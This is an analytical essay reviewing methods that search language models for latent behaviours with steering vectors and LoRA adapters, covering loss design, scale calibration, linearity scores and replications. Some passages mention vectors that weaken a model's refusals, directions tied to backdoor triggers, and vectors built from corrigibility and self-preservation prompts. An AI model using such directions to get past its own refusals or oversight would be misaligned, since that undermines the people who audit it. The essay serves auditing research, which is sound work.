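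The author started with the divergence alone. The adapted model "collapsed into gibberish" because it spread its probability too evenly over the vocabulary. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how that can happen. Suppose the first two are sensible ways to begin an answer and the third is nonsense, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01:

| Adapted distribution $Q$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ | Entropy of $Q$ |
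|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible tokens swapped: (0.39, 0.60, 0.01) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Even: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| Confident nonsense: (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.11 |

The search is meant to find changes like the swap, but the swap scores lowest. An even spread scores four times as high in one direction of the KL divergence and ten times as high in the other. The reward for spreading is even larger with a real vocabulary. Qwen2.5 has about 151,600 regular tokens, and if $Q$ were even over all of them, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ would be 11.9 minus the entropy of $P$.

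Penalising entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, would not fix this example at the post's weights. With $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, subtracting 0.3 times the entropy from 1.1 times the divergence gives −0.12 for the swap and 0.09 for the even spread, so the even spread still scores higher. A larger penalty would reverse that order, but it would also favour the confident nonsense in the last row, which has the lowest entropy of all. Nothing in the loss measures coherence.

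The search could still find fluent text for reasons outside the loss, since the adapters have a low rank and training is short. These limits matter especially for $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which has no maximum because it grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero on any token that $P$ allows. The author writes that the LoRAs "converged" to recognisable behaviours after one epoch, but with this direction of the divergence they cannot have reached an optimum, and where they end up depends partly on when training stops.

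### Whether the added term makes the model more confident

According to the post, the added term encourages more confident predictions. That is doubtful if the token is an ordinary sample from $Q$ and training treats it as fixed. On average, the gradient of the term is then

$$-\sum_y Q(y)\,\nabla\log Q(y)=-\sum_y\nabla Q(y)=-\nabla\sum_y Q(y)=0$$

since the probabilities always add up to 1. The three-token example shows the cancellation. A gradient step on this term raises the score of the sampled token and lowers the others. These are the changes to the three scores for a step of size 1, starting from $Q=(0.60,\,0.39,\,0.01)$:

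| Sampled token | How often | Change to the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | +0.40, −0.39, −0.01 |
| Second | 39% | −0.60, +0.61, −0.01 |
| Third | 1% | −0.60, −0.39, +0.99 |

Every column averages to zero when the rows are weighted by how often they occur. The likely token gets many small pushes up and fewer large pushes down.

The term's average value equals the entropy of $Q$, so it looks like a remedy. But lowering the entropy requires accounting for how a change in $Q$ affects which tokens are sampled, and holding the sample fixed leaves out that effect.

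The author nevertheless reports that adding the term stopped the collapse, so something else must have helped. It may have been how the token was sampled. If the token came from a distribution $S$, the scores change by $S-Q$ on average. Many text generators sample at a temperature below 1, which favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, $S$ would be about (0.70, 0.30, 0.00), so the first token's score would rise by 0.10 on average and the other two would fall. Always taking the most likely token would sharpen $Q$ much faster. However, the author says only that the token was sampled from $Q$, which ordinarily means a temperature of 1.

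The optimiser could have a similar effect. AdamW divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so at the first step only the sign is left. In the example, the first token's score would go up 60% of the time and down 40% by equal amounts, so it would rise on average. AdamW adjusts the adapters' entries rather than the scores, and after a few steps it averages over several gradients, both of which weaken the argument.

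Noise alone might have been enough. A perfectly even distribution has the highest possible entropy, so any random change makes it less even. A high learning rate, such as 0.1, would make these changes large. If so, the extra term would prevent the collapse without favouring confidence in general.

The same noise probably helps determine what each run finds. Training usually starts a LoRA with $B=0$, so $Q$ starts equal to $P$, where the divergence is at its minimum and its slope is zero. The first update therefore comes entirely from the sampled tokens, and the divergence only amplifies the difference they make. Together with the random starting values of $A$, this could explain why 20 runs with the same loss ended in different behaviours.

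These explanations would be easy to test. A program can compute the entropy of $Q$, $-\sum_y Q(y)\ln Q(y)$, exactly and differentiate it without sampling. Runs with this exact penalty, with the sampled term and with neither, all from the same random seeds, would show which ingredient keeps the text readable. The author describes only the informal comparison between the divergence alone and the full loss.

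### From adapters to vectors

To get a steering vector from a LoRA, the author ran the adapted and the original model on the same prompts and averaged the difference in activations at each block $\ell$:

$$v_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts}}\big[h_\ell^{\text{LoRA}}-h_\ell^{\text{base}}\big]$$

The post describes this as the method of Panickssery and colleagues, contrastive activation addition (CAA). The arithmetic is the same, but CAA compares one model's activations on two texts, while here the comparison is between two models' activations on the same text. Averaging keeps only the part of the adapters' effect that is common to all prompts.

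If every block has an adapter and the activations come from the residual stream, the difference at block 10 also includes what the adapters in blocks 1 to 9 contributed. Suppose each of the 48 adapters adds one unit along the same direction and the blocks just pass it on. The difference is then 1 after the first block and 48 after the last. Adding all 48 extracted vectors back at full strength would add 1 + 2 + … + 48 = 1,176 units in total, while the adapters added only 48. Adding a single block's vector avoids this overcounting.

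*Causal-Steer* also compares activations on identical inputs with and without a LoRA, but it removes noise with principal component analysis and replaces the mean with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to a few unusual prompts. Its LoRA is trained with a contrastive objective meant to capture a style, so the search for the behaviour is not unsupervised. The extraction step would work equally well on an unsupervised adapter.

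### The linearity score

The author next tested how much of each LoRA's behaviour its vector preserved. The LoRA answered 96 prompts not used in its training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, compared these answers with the original model's in six random batches and wrote one description per batch of what had changed, such as "more assertive" or "avoids pleasantries". The author then replaced the LoRA with its vector and repeated the procedure to get six more descriptions.

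Comparing every description in one set with every description in the other gives a 6 by 6 table $S$ of cosine similarities. The linearity score pairs the descriptions off so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and normalises the sum. If the normalisation is a simple average, the score is

$$\text{linearity}=\frac16\,\max_\pi\sum_{i=1}^{6}S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

where $\pi$ runs over the 720 ways to pair the two sets. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Simply taking the most similar pair first can go wrong. With two descriptions on each side and similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 in the first row and 0.85 and 0.60 in the second, starting with the 0.90 leaves 0.60 for the other pair, an average of 0.75. The better pairing uses 0.80 and 0.85 and averages 0.825.

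The 20 scores ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86. They are hard to interpret without a baseline, because all the descriptions come from the same model, answer the same question and concern changes to the same assistant, so even descriptions of unrelated behaviours may be quite similar. Choosing the best pairing raises the score further. Scoring each LoRA's descriptions against the vectors of the other 19 would provide a baseline of 380 mismatched pairs without generating any more text. If those pairs averaged 0.75, most of the reported range would mean very little. A second set of descriptions of the same LoRA's answers would show how high the score can go.

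The score also does not measure strength, since a vector that makes answers slightly preachy and a LoRA that turns every answer into a sermon could both be described as "more preachy". The test has a small leak as well, because the author included the 96 test prompts when averaging the activation differences for the vector, but did not train the LoRA on them. This matters less than the missing baseline, since an average over 480 prompts probably cannot fit any one of them closely.

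### What the twenty runs found

The author counts the five highest-scoring of the 20 LoRAs (25%) as successes. Three of the five produced vectors that the author calls cleanly steerable, one each for asking follow-up questions, empathy and preachiness. By that stricter standard the success rate is 15%, but with only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 5% to 36%.

The evidence for the follow-up vector is the most objective of the three. The author counted question marks in the answers to the test prompts, and the count rose with the vector's strength until the text began to break down. For empathy, the author wrote 28 prompts that called for no, medium or high empathy, then had Gemini pick the more empathetic of two answers without telling it which came from the steered model. The author ran the same kind of test for preachiness. Both vectors had the expected effect within the usable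 range of strengths.

The remaining two are less clear. One made the model identify itself as an AI more often than usual. The LoRA and its vector both had this effect, but it did not generalise well, which the author tentatively attributes to the prompts. Gemini described the other as adding a third character to the conversation. When the author subtracted this vector, the model reliably wrote alliterative, poetic text. The author suspects that the vector mixes two directions, one for the extra character and a larger, negative one for alliteration. This would explain why only subtracting the vector visibly affected alliteration, since pushing the model away from alliteration changes nothing when it wasn't going to alliterate anyway. Nobody has confirmed this by separating the two directions.

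The project relies heavily on Gemini, which wrote the descriptions behind the linearity score, suggested labels and judged two of the three follow-up experiments. If Gemini tends to notice tone and overlook, say, factual errors, the project would miss a LoRA that changed only the facts. The linearity score would not reveal the gap, because Gemini would overlook the same errors in both sets of descriptions. A second judge or human readers would help, as would more counts like the one of question marks. The author also had no time for ablations on the prompts, so the success rate comes from one model and one unusual set of prompts.

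The author was most surprised by a LoRA that made the model brash and rude on almost every prompt, but whose vector could not reproduce the rudeness. The LoRA's linearity score was 0.80, in the upper half of the range, which is further reason to distrust the score. The author wonders whether some "subtle misalignments are expressed non-linearly". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Tübingen, gives some support to this possibility. It found that steering was less reliable when the activation differences behind a vector pointed in less similar directions, and took this as a sign that no single direction represents the behaviour well.

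But the extraction could also be at fault, since trained vectors did much better than extracted ones in the comparison by Gröger and colleagues. One of the styles they tested, a "grumpy critic", is close to rudeness. For the critic, speaking French and speaking like a pirate, the extracted vectors did no better than the unaltered model, even at the best of five strengths, while the trained ones scored between 0.19 and 0.43. Extraction came close only for bullet points, where it scored 0.88 and training scored 0.89. Their extracted vectors did not come from a LoRA, so the comparison is indirect.

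Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that some LoRAs do amount to a constant vector. For the rude LoRA, the obvious next step is to train a vector on the LoRA's own answers. If that vector also makes the model rude, the problem was the averaging. Another way to extract the vector would be to use Kunda and colleagues' method, which differentiates the activations with respect to the adapter's strength. They have tried it on supervised LoRAs for stylistic habits, again, such as bullet points and archaic language.

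### Sets of distinct adapters in image models

Two of the 20 runs can find the same behaviour, because the loss only requires each run to differ from the original model. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in image generators by giving each adapter its own direction before training.

They worked with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, so that the same prompt gives a different picture for each random seed. The procedure is as follows:

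1. Choose a prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and generate about 5,000 images from different seeds.
2. Convert each image, including the model's estimates of the final image at intermediate steps, into a vector with CLIP, a network trained to place images near captions that fit them.
3. Find the principal components of these vectors, which are the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most.
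4. Train one LoRA for each component $v_i$. If $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change that the LoRA causes in an image's CLIP vector, the loss is $1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,\,v_i)$.

The decomposition therefore applies to the variety in the model's output, as CLIP represents it, not to the weights or activations. Training pushes each LoRA to move images in a consistent direction across seeds. The targets are exactly perpendicular, but two LoRAs that each reach a cosine of 0.9 with their own targets could still have effects only 38 degrees apart.

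Gandikota and colleagues used 40 components and rank-1 adapters by default. Adding more components helped little, and rank-1 adapters did better than higher-rank ones on a fixed training budget. To find art styles, they used the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and compared the results with images generated from a hand-collected list of 4,388 artists' names. Ten unsupervised adapters matched that collection as closely as 64 adapters built for styles chosen in advance. People comparing grids of images found the output of three randomly chosen adapters more diverse than the plain model's in 72% of cases. Adapters for "person", found with a face-recognition network in place of CLIP, also worked on "police", "athlete" and even "dog", so some of the directions generalise well beyond the prompt used to find them.

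Copying this recipe for text would mean sampling thousands of answers to a prompt, converting them into vectors with a text encoder, and training one adapter per principal component. In a diffusion model, gradients can flow from CLIP through the estimated image back to the adapter, but they can't pass through sampled words. Reinforcement learning could get around this by using the cosine as a reward. The search would also be limited to differences that the encoder captures. Gandikota and colleagues warn that CLIP's biases carry over into their directions, and a text encoder that mostly captures topic would produce adapters that change the topic.

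A more basic limitation for an auditor is that the components describe only variation the model already shows from one seed to the next. A latent behaviour, as defined here, does not appear on the given prompts, so it would not contribute to the components. An adapter might still uncover new behaviour by pushing the model past its usual range, but the method does not optimise for this. A loss that rewards distance from the original model can find behaviours outside that range.

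One could keep that kind of loss and still make the adapters differ from each other. Reinforcement learning researchers have long trained sets of distinct "skills" by maximising the mutual information between a skill's index and the behaviour it produces, which is high when an observer can tell from the behaviour which skill was active. *UpSkill* (2026) applies this idea to language models. For $K$ equally likely adapters with output distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$ and average $\bar Q$, the mutual information is

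$$I=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q_k\,\|\,\bar Q\big)$$

This is again a KL divergence, but each adapter now moves away from the average of the set. Adapters that all spread their probability evenly are identical and score zero, so the score no longer rewards the collapse that the LessWrong author ran into. The score also cannot exceed $\ln K$, about 3.0 for 20 adapters, so once the outputs are easy to tell apart, making them more extreme does not raise it. But twenty different kinds of gibberish would still reach the maximum. *UpSkill* also trains with rewards for verifiably correct answers, which an unsupervised search cannot do.

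## Choosing strength and layers, and getting varied results

The objectives leave several choices to the researcher, and a poor choice can make a good search look useless. The most important choice is the scale $R$, which has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough to avoid producing gibberish. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack calls such a value "Goldilocks", and he often found one for adapters as well as for vectors.

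### Why there is a usable range

Mack attributes the range to the way trained networks damp most disturbances. A toy model shows how damping can give one vector a usable range and another none. Suppose a circuit switches on once the residual stream moves 2 units along some direction $v$, and any change longer than 10 units ruins the text. A learned vector with 0.8 of its length along $v$ switches the circuit on at $R=2.5$, so its usable range runs from 2.5 to 10. A random vector in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has about 1/64 of its length along $v$, so it would need $R=128$, far above the limit of 10.

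Real models have many circuits, and the breaking point probably differs between directions. Mack cites quantitative evidence for damping, but it comes from image classifiers, not language models.

Mack expects a larger $R$ within the usable range to bring out more varied but less meaningful behaviours. To find the directions that matter most, he would keep $R$ small and use the extra compute for more restarts.

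A commenter under the post suggested that $R$ only has to be large enough to leave an "activation plateau", a region around the normal activations where changes have little effect downstream. If such plateaus are common, the slope at zero should be a poor predictor of what a larger push will do. Ayyub and Strand's results are partial evidence against this. Their vectors use only the slope, yet on seven evaluations they closely tracked the full search when measured by the model's preference for one first token over another. The full search did modestly better when a language model judged the generated text.

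Holding the length of the change constant may also be a mistake. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a change of a given length can be ordinary in one direction and extreme in another. Another commenter proposed limiting how unusual the change is compared with real activations. That might well reduce gibberish, but it could also exclude directions an auditor wants to find, such as one activated only by a backdoor trigger that is missing from the data.

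### Random vectors of equal length

The claim that random vectors have no usable range rests largely on what Mack calls a subjective impression, though his notebooks include random vectors at the same $R$ as the learned ones, so readers can compare them. One commenter expected random vectors to work about as well as learned ones if they were somewhat longer. The reply cited only Mack's impression.

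Comparing learned vectors with random ones of the same length doesn't settle this, because the search selects vectors that have a large effect at that length. A more informative test would lengthen each random vector until it changed the target layer's activations as much as the learned one did. Raters who didn't know which vectors were learned could then count the fluent, distinct behaviours each set produced. If the learned vectors still produced more, the search would be doing more than finding an efficient way to disturb the model.

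The distribution of the random vectors matters too. A researcher in another comment thread reported that in GPT-2, uniformly random directions had much less effect than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. Mack probably drew his vectors uniformly, which would make them a weak baseline.

A fair baseline is harder to match for an adapter, because two adapters with the same $R$ can make additions of very different sizes. The baseline would have to match the size of the addition or the size of its effect at the target layer.

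### Calibrating the scale

Mack tuned $R$ by hand in his first experiments. For deep causal transcoders (DCTs) he proposed a calibration procedure, which looks for a scale at which the model's response is noticeably non-linear but not yet dominated by noise:

1. Draw several random directions $v_\ell$ of length 1 at the source layer.
2. For each one, compute $u_\ell=Jv_\ell$. This is how far the target layer would move per unit of length if the response were linear.
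3. Measure how wrong the linear prediction is at scale $R$, summed over the directions:
$$E(R)=\sum_\ell\big\|\Delta(Rv_\ell)-R\,u_\ell\big\|^2$$
4. Use a root-finding routine to find the $R$ at which $E(R)$ equals a chosen target $\lambda$.

Mack used $\lambda=0.5$ for all his exponential DCTs. With a single direction, if the non-linear part of the response has length $0.1R^2$, then $E(R)=(0.1R^2)^2=0.01R^4$. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives $R^4=50$, so $R$ is about 2.66.

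As written, the formula sums the errors instead of averaging them, so ten directions like this one would give $R=1.50$ and a hundred would give $R=0.84$. A model with larger activations would also reach the target at a smaller $R$, even if it behaved identically. Dividing the error by the size of the linear response would remove both problems.

The procedure replaces one setting with another, so it helps only if the same $\lambda$ works in many cases. Mack found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked across several models of roughly 7 billion parameters, but he presents this as preliminary. He also had the impression that Qwen1.5-7B was less sensitive to $R$ than Mistral-7B.

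On a modified version of Mistral-7B, the calibrated scale was too small to bring out anything meaningful, and Mack had to apply the vectors at four times that scale. This is a large error in the calibration, since quadrupling $R$ in the toy case multiplies the error by 256. But the vectors he had trained at the smaller scale still worked at the larger one, so finding a good direction may require less precision in $R$ than applying it does.

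One possible cause is that Mack uses the same $R$ for training and for applying the vectors. He justifies this by assuming that non-linearity sets in at about the same length for all important directions. But the calibration measures that length on random directions, which are mostly unimportant by the damping argument. Non-linearity may set in at a different length for important directions.

The same steps could calibrate an adapter, with random rank-1 matrices in place of random directions. This is untested. The result would depend more on the prompts, because an adapter adds different amounts at different tokens.

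### Source and target layers

The source layer needs to be early enough to influence how the model approaches its answer, and the target layer late enough for that influence to show. An illustration in Mack's first post uses layers 6 and 10. His DCT experiments mostly use layers 10 and 20.

There are two reasons to leave a fairly long gap between the two layers. If the effects of unimportant directions fade within a few layers, a distant target layer filters them out. The search can also only detect a circuit whose steps all fall within the gap, so a longer gap lets it detect more circuits.

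One drawback of a longer gap between the source and target layers is that each forward and backward pass takes more compute. The network may also erase directions in the residual stream or reuse them for something else, so an effect could vanish or change its meaning before the target layer. For a DCT, a longer gap also adds computation that a network with one hidden layer cannot reproduce.

Mack also looked at whether the gap has to grow with the depth of the model. He trained a DCT on the 64-layer Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, using the same layers (10 to 20) and the same $\lambda$ as on the 32-layer Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, and the results looked similar. Those layers span about 31% to 63% of the smaller model's depth but 16% to 31% of the larger model's, so relative position seems to matter less than one might guess. A fixed gap would be convenient, because more hardware can process a wider model in parallel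 but must still go through its layers one after another. The evidence is a couple of hours of experiments with one prompt, plus some earlier tinkering on deeper models.

A fixed gap can still miss circuits elsewhere. Mack suggests eventually training DCTs from several source layers. Ayyub and Strand avoid the choice by trying every pair of layers. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and therefore 780 pairs. At about 15 forward passes per pair, that takes roughly 11,700 passes. This is a manageable amount of compute, but someone has to go through the vectors afterwards.

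The output-based adapter runs on Qwen didn't require choosing layers, because they used an adapter in every block and measured the change in next-token probabilities.

### A replication on Llama-3.2-1B

Two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety research, tested the original vector search on a different model family in 2024. *ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes their four-day project, in which they trained 128 steering vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from a single prompt. They put the source layer about a quarter of the way through the model's 16 layers and the target layer about three quarters of the way through, a gap of eight layers.

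Finding $R$ took them longer. They tried a range of values, and for each one they measured how often GPT-4o-mini judged the answers comprehensible and used a sentence-embedding model to compare answers from different vectors. Comprehensibility began to fall above $R=0.55$. Answers were a mix of sensible and nonsensical until about 0.9, and beyond that most were nonsense. The comparison score peaked at about 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value they had already chosen by reading the answers.

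They recommend this peak as a rule of thumb for choosing $R$, but it is unclear what the score measures. They call it a diversity score but define it as mean cosine similarity, which is high when answers are alike. By that definition, the peak is the scale at which different vectors had the most similar effects. Yet they explain the low scores at large $R$ by saying that the model's output became repetitive and the embedding model scored those answers as similar, which makes sense only if a low score means similar answers. The definition and the explanation can't both be right, so anyone who wants to reuse the rule should check the code first.

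Several of the vectors had recognisable effects. Three made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, although the German was poor. When asked how many legs a dog has, the model gave a garbled reply that included the English word "Legs". Two others made it adopt the manner of a crisis helpline. With one of these, it answered a request for a haiku about flowers with "I'm here to listen" and a question about the nearest airport with helpline numbers. The two researchers suspect that Meta deliberately trained this manner into the model.

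They did not find a counterpart to the original post's Minecraft vector, which made Qwen-14B-Chat treat questions as being about the game. They also didn't try to detect backdoors or train any adapters. The project shows that the vector search works outside the Qwen family, on a model with about a billion parameters, but they don't report what fraction of the 128 vectors were meaningful.

### Four ways to ask for variety

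A search that returns the same behaviour a hundred times is of little use to an auditor. The methods described earlier try to prevent this in different ways:

| Method | How it separates the results | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | Each search starts from a new random vector | Strong directions come up repeatedly and weak ones rarely |
| Hard orthogonality | Each new vector must be perpendicular to all earlier ones | It rules out real directions that overlap with earlier results |
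| Orthogonalising at each step | The algorithm makes the estimates perpendicular before every update, then lets them move | Two estimates can drift back together in the last update |
| Similarity penalty | The objective loses value when two factors resemble each other | Factors with perpendicular inputs escape the penalty |

Mack found a hard orthogonality constraint useful for getting varied vectors efficiently, especially on larger models such as Qwen-14B. A commenter doubted it would help much, because later layers could map orthogonal vectors to the same place.

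The similarity penalty can miss such cases, even though it compares the output directions as well. In the exponential DCT, it is multiplied by $e^{\langle v,v'\rangle}-1$, which is zero when the input directions $v$ and $v'$ are perpendicular, even if the output directions are identical. This is reasonable in a decomposition, because two such factors describe different parts of the response map. But it means that none of the four methods prevents a search from returning different vectors with the same effect.

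The commenter proposed to learn a whole set of vectors at once and maximise the distances between their effects at the target layer:

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K}\ \sum_{i<j}\big\|Z(\theta_i)-Z(\theta_j)\big\|$$

This measures variety after the later layers have run. The commenter also foresaw the likely failure, in which each vector produces its own kind of gibberish. The objective would therefore need another term to keep the activations fairly close to normal.

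### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors that write code

The commenter's worry turned out to be justified. Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector from Mack's search that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code, whatever the question. He then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

1. Add the coding vector at layer 8 and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
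2. Start a new vector and adjust it so that the average at layer 16 comes as close as possible to the recorded one.
3. After each adjustment, remove any component along the coding vector or any vector already found.
4. Keep the result and start again.

The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be mutually perpendicular. The procedure produced 1,558 before the remaining vectors shrank towards zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python and occasionally in something like JavaScript. After that, failures became more common, and by about the 1,032nd vector most no longer made the model write code.

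Jacob G-W also compared next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original. The KL divergence stayed close to zero for about the first 700 vectors. But he measured it only at the last token of one prompt, so a low value shows only that two vectors give similar probabilities for the first token of the answer. Much of the code was meaningless, and the vectors may differ in ways that a better model would reveal.

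The original vector had a length of 7, while the copies needed a length of about 20. When he shortened some of the copies to 7, they no longer produced code.

It is still unclear why so many vectors work. Jacob G-W offers two hypotheses and thinks neither is fully correct. The first is that a model that combines a common concept, such as code, with many others might store it in several directions and use whichever interferes least. If so, more common concepts should have more copies. Consistent with this, he found fewer close copies of a vector that made the model speak as an alien species and of one that made it pose science and maths problems, but he noticed the pattern only afterwards. He also doubts that a model would need 800 directions for one concept.

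The second hypothesis is that the copies are adversarial: they exploit quirks of the network that never come up in normal use. Their greater length supports this, although the search did nothing to keep the vectors short. But the copies also work on other prompts, and it isn't obvious why a search for quirks should find more of them for code than for aliens. He suggests having the model write code normally and checking whether any of the copied directions are active.

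Commenters proposed a simpler explanation: every copy contains a little of one true coding direction $d$ and a lot of padding that doesn't affect the model. For example, if $r$ is perpendicular to $d$, has the same length, and has no effect, then $d+r$ and $d-r$ would both make the model write code, even though they are perpendicular to each other.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that such padding often does nothing. Its test added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in a Llama and a Qwen model, then compared the results on 100 held-out prompts. The difference averaged 0.119 standard deviations on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen, which the paper counts as negligible. (The individual results it lists average 0.107 and 0.140, so something in the calculation differs slightly.)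 Each sum steered about as well as the original vector, though it pointed 45 degrees away if the original also had length 1.

For 800 vectors, the shared part has to be very small. The squared cosines between a set of perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1. If all 800 vectors have the same cosine with $d$, that cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 has at most 0.71 units along $d$. Shortening it to length 7 leaves at most 0.25 units, which could explain why the shortened copies failed.

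Averages of the copies fit this explanation too. The average of the first 20 vectors produced no code, but its length was only $20/\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5, because the vectors were perpendicular and each had length 20. Single copies had already failed at a greater length. After a commenter pointed this out, Jacob G-W scaled the averages back up and got code again. Scaled averages of the alien and science vectors gave more mixed results.

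The explanation makes a risky prediction, though. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically has about 0.44 units along $d$, pointing either way, and about one in twenty has more than 0.71 units pointing the same way as $d$. If 0.71 units were enough, roughly one in twenty random vectors of this length should make the model write code. A more direct test would estimate $d$ from the average of the copies and remove it from each of them. This would shorten each copy by less than 0.1%, so if the model then stopped writing code, the shared direction would have been responsible.

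Another commenter found that the copies produce nearly parallel activations at layer 16, and wasn't surprised that many inputs lead to one output. That is probably true, but the search trained the copies to match at layer 16, so their similarity there doesn't explain why so many matches exist.

DCTs offer related evidence. A single run produced many moderately overlapping vectors that all weakened a model's refusals. Their average worked better than a typical vector but worse than the best one, which would be surprising if they were all noisy copies of a single direction.

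### What would make two adapters different

Comparing adapters by their weights is even less informative. The same change to a weight matrix can come from different pairs of thin matrices, since for any invertible $r\times r$ matrix $M$

$$BA=(BM)(M^{-1}A)$$

Two adapters can have different matrices $A$ and $B$ but the same product $BA$. The simplest case is flipping the signs of a column of $B$ and the matching row of $A$. A researcher should therefore at least compare the products.

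Different products can also do the same thing on the training prompt. Take a rank-1 adapter and a prompt with two tokens, whose MLP activations are $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. These two reading directions have practically nothing in common:

| Reading direction | Reading at token 1 | Reading at token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.99,\ 0)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| $(0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0,\ 0.99)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

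The two reading directions have a cosine similarity of 0.02, but adapters that combine them with the same writing direction make identical additions at both tokens. In a real MLP with 16,384 hidden dimensions, a 30-token prompt leaves at least 16,354 dimensions in which reading directions can differ without any effect on that prompt. Requiring perpendicular reading directions would therefore do almost nothing to produce varied behaviour. Adapters that write different vectors can also produce similar behaviour, since the "write code" result shows that later layers can treat very different additions alike.

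The two adapters in the table do behave differently on a prompt that activates the third or fourth dimension, so researchers should compare adapters on prompts outside the training set, using whole answers and not just the first token. They could measure how far each pair's next-token probabilities diverge along the same text, or group the answers by what changed and count the groups. With either method, they would have to discard incoherent answers first, because adapters that produce different kinds of gibberish would otherwise look like the most varied set.

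## The data the search needs

Researchers need data at three points, even when the search uses no labels. First, they need prompts to run the search on. The search returns dozens or hundreds of vectors or adapters, so they then need data to choose among them. Finally, they need new prompts to test whether the chosen one works outside the data that produced it. Claims that a method works from a single prompt usually refer only to the search.

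| Method | What it finds | Data for the search | How researchers chose among the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation search | Vectors and adapters | One prompt | Read the answers, or measured accuracy on similar prompts |
| DCT | Vectors | About 8 to 12 prompts, though one can be enough | Scored every vector for a known behaviour on 32 prompts |
| Search for a different output distribution | Adapters | 384 prompts | Compared each adapter with its extracted vector on 96 prompts |
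| CAA | Vectors | Labelled pairs | Little to choose, with one vector per behaviour and layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Vectors | A large text corpus | Often looked for the direction that best matches a known concept |

The amounts people used may not be the minimum needed. Nobody seems to have checked whether the output-based adapter search would work with ten prompts instead of 384.

### The sample-size experiment

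Mack varied the number of prompts systematically for DCTs, which produce vectors. He used a set of 521 similar prompts and measured one known behaviour, whether the model goes along with a request or declines it. The procedure was:

1. Shuffle the prompts.
2. Train a DCT with 512 factors on the first 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 of them.
3. Score all 512 vectors on the first 32 prompts and keep the best one.
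4. Score that vector on the last 100 prompts.
5. Repeat this for ten shuffles and for each version of the DCT.

The score was the difference between the model's logits (its outputs before the softmax) for two opening words, one typical of each response. A difference of 8 means one word is about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

The number of prompts made little difference. The exponential, quadratic and approximate linear versions all scored around 8 at every training size, while the exact linear version stayed near −6. The exponential version seemed to get slightly worse beyond 12 prompts, but the error bars were wide. Mack suspects that the score is an imperfect measure of the behaviour, or that ten shuffles were too few. He suggests 12 prompts as a default and thinks 8 may be enough.

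Mack set the scale for every run on a fixed sample of eight prompts, so even a DCT trained on two prompts depended on more than two. The 32 prompts used to choose a vector included the training prompts, because both sets came from the start of the shuffled data. The 100 test prompts were separate, so this overlap doesn't inflate the final scores.

A separate test set is essential when there are 512 candidates. Suppose none of the vectors had any effect, and each one's score varied randomly around zero from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 4. Averaged over 32 prompts, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The best of 512 independent averages would still be about 2.1, but the same vector would average around zero on fresh prompts.

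The main limitation is that the experiment tracks only the best vector for one behaviour. If the prompts all raise the same issue, it is not very surprising that two are enough to find a vector for it. An auditor also wants to know whether more prompts, or more varied ones, would bring out more behaviours, which can't be inferred from a flat curve for the best vector.

For Qwen3-14B, Ayyub and Strand computed one set of vectors from a single prompt about corrigibility and another from 32 prompts drawn from two datasets, one on corrigibility and one on self-preservation. The two sets performed similarly, and adding the self-preservation prompts didn't noticeably help the vectors generalise to that dataset. Their CAA vector, built from 150 prompts, steered the model less than the single-prompt vectors did, although it never stopped the model from giving a clear answer.

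### Why a few prompts can be enough

A sparse autoencoder learns a feature from text in which the feature is active. If the feature is active at one token in a million, a corpus of 100 million tokens contains about 100 examples, and a prompt of 20 tokens almost certainly contains none. A steering search can work without an example because it can add the feature's direction to the activations and measure the effect. The circuit that responds to the direction is in the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

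Each measurement also yields a lot of information, because one backward pass gives the slope of the objective along every dimension of the residual stream. So most of the information comes from the model, and the prompt mainly determines where the search measures the derivatives. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, which need a large dataset to learn all the relevant features.

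Averaging over several prompts helps cancel the effects peculiar to each one. If those effects are independent, they shrink by a factor of the square root of the number of prompts, to 71% of their original size with two prompts, 29% with 12 and 25% with 16. This would explain why going from 12 prompts to 16 changed so little. It doesn't by itself explain why two prompts did about as well as 12, but the effects may have been small to begin with because the prompts were so similar.

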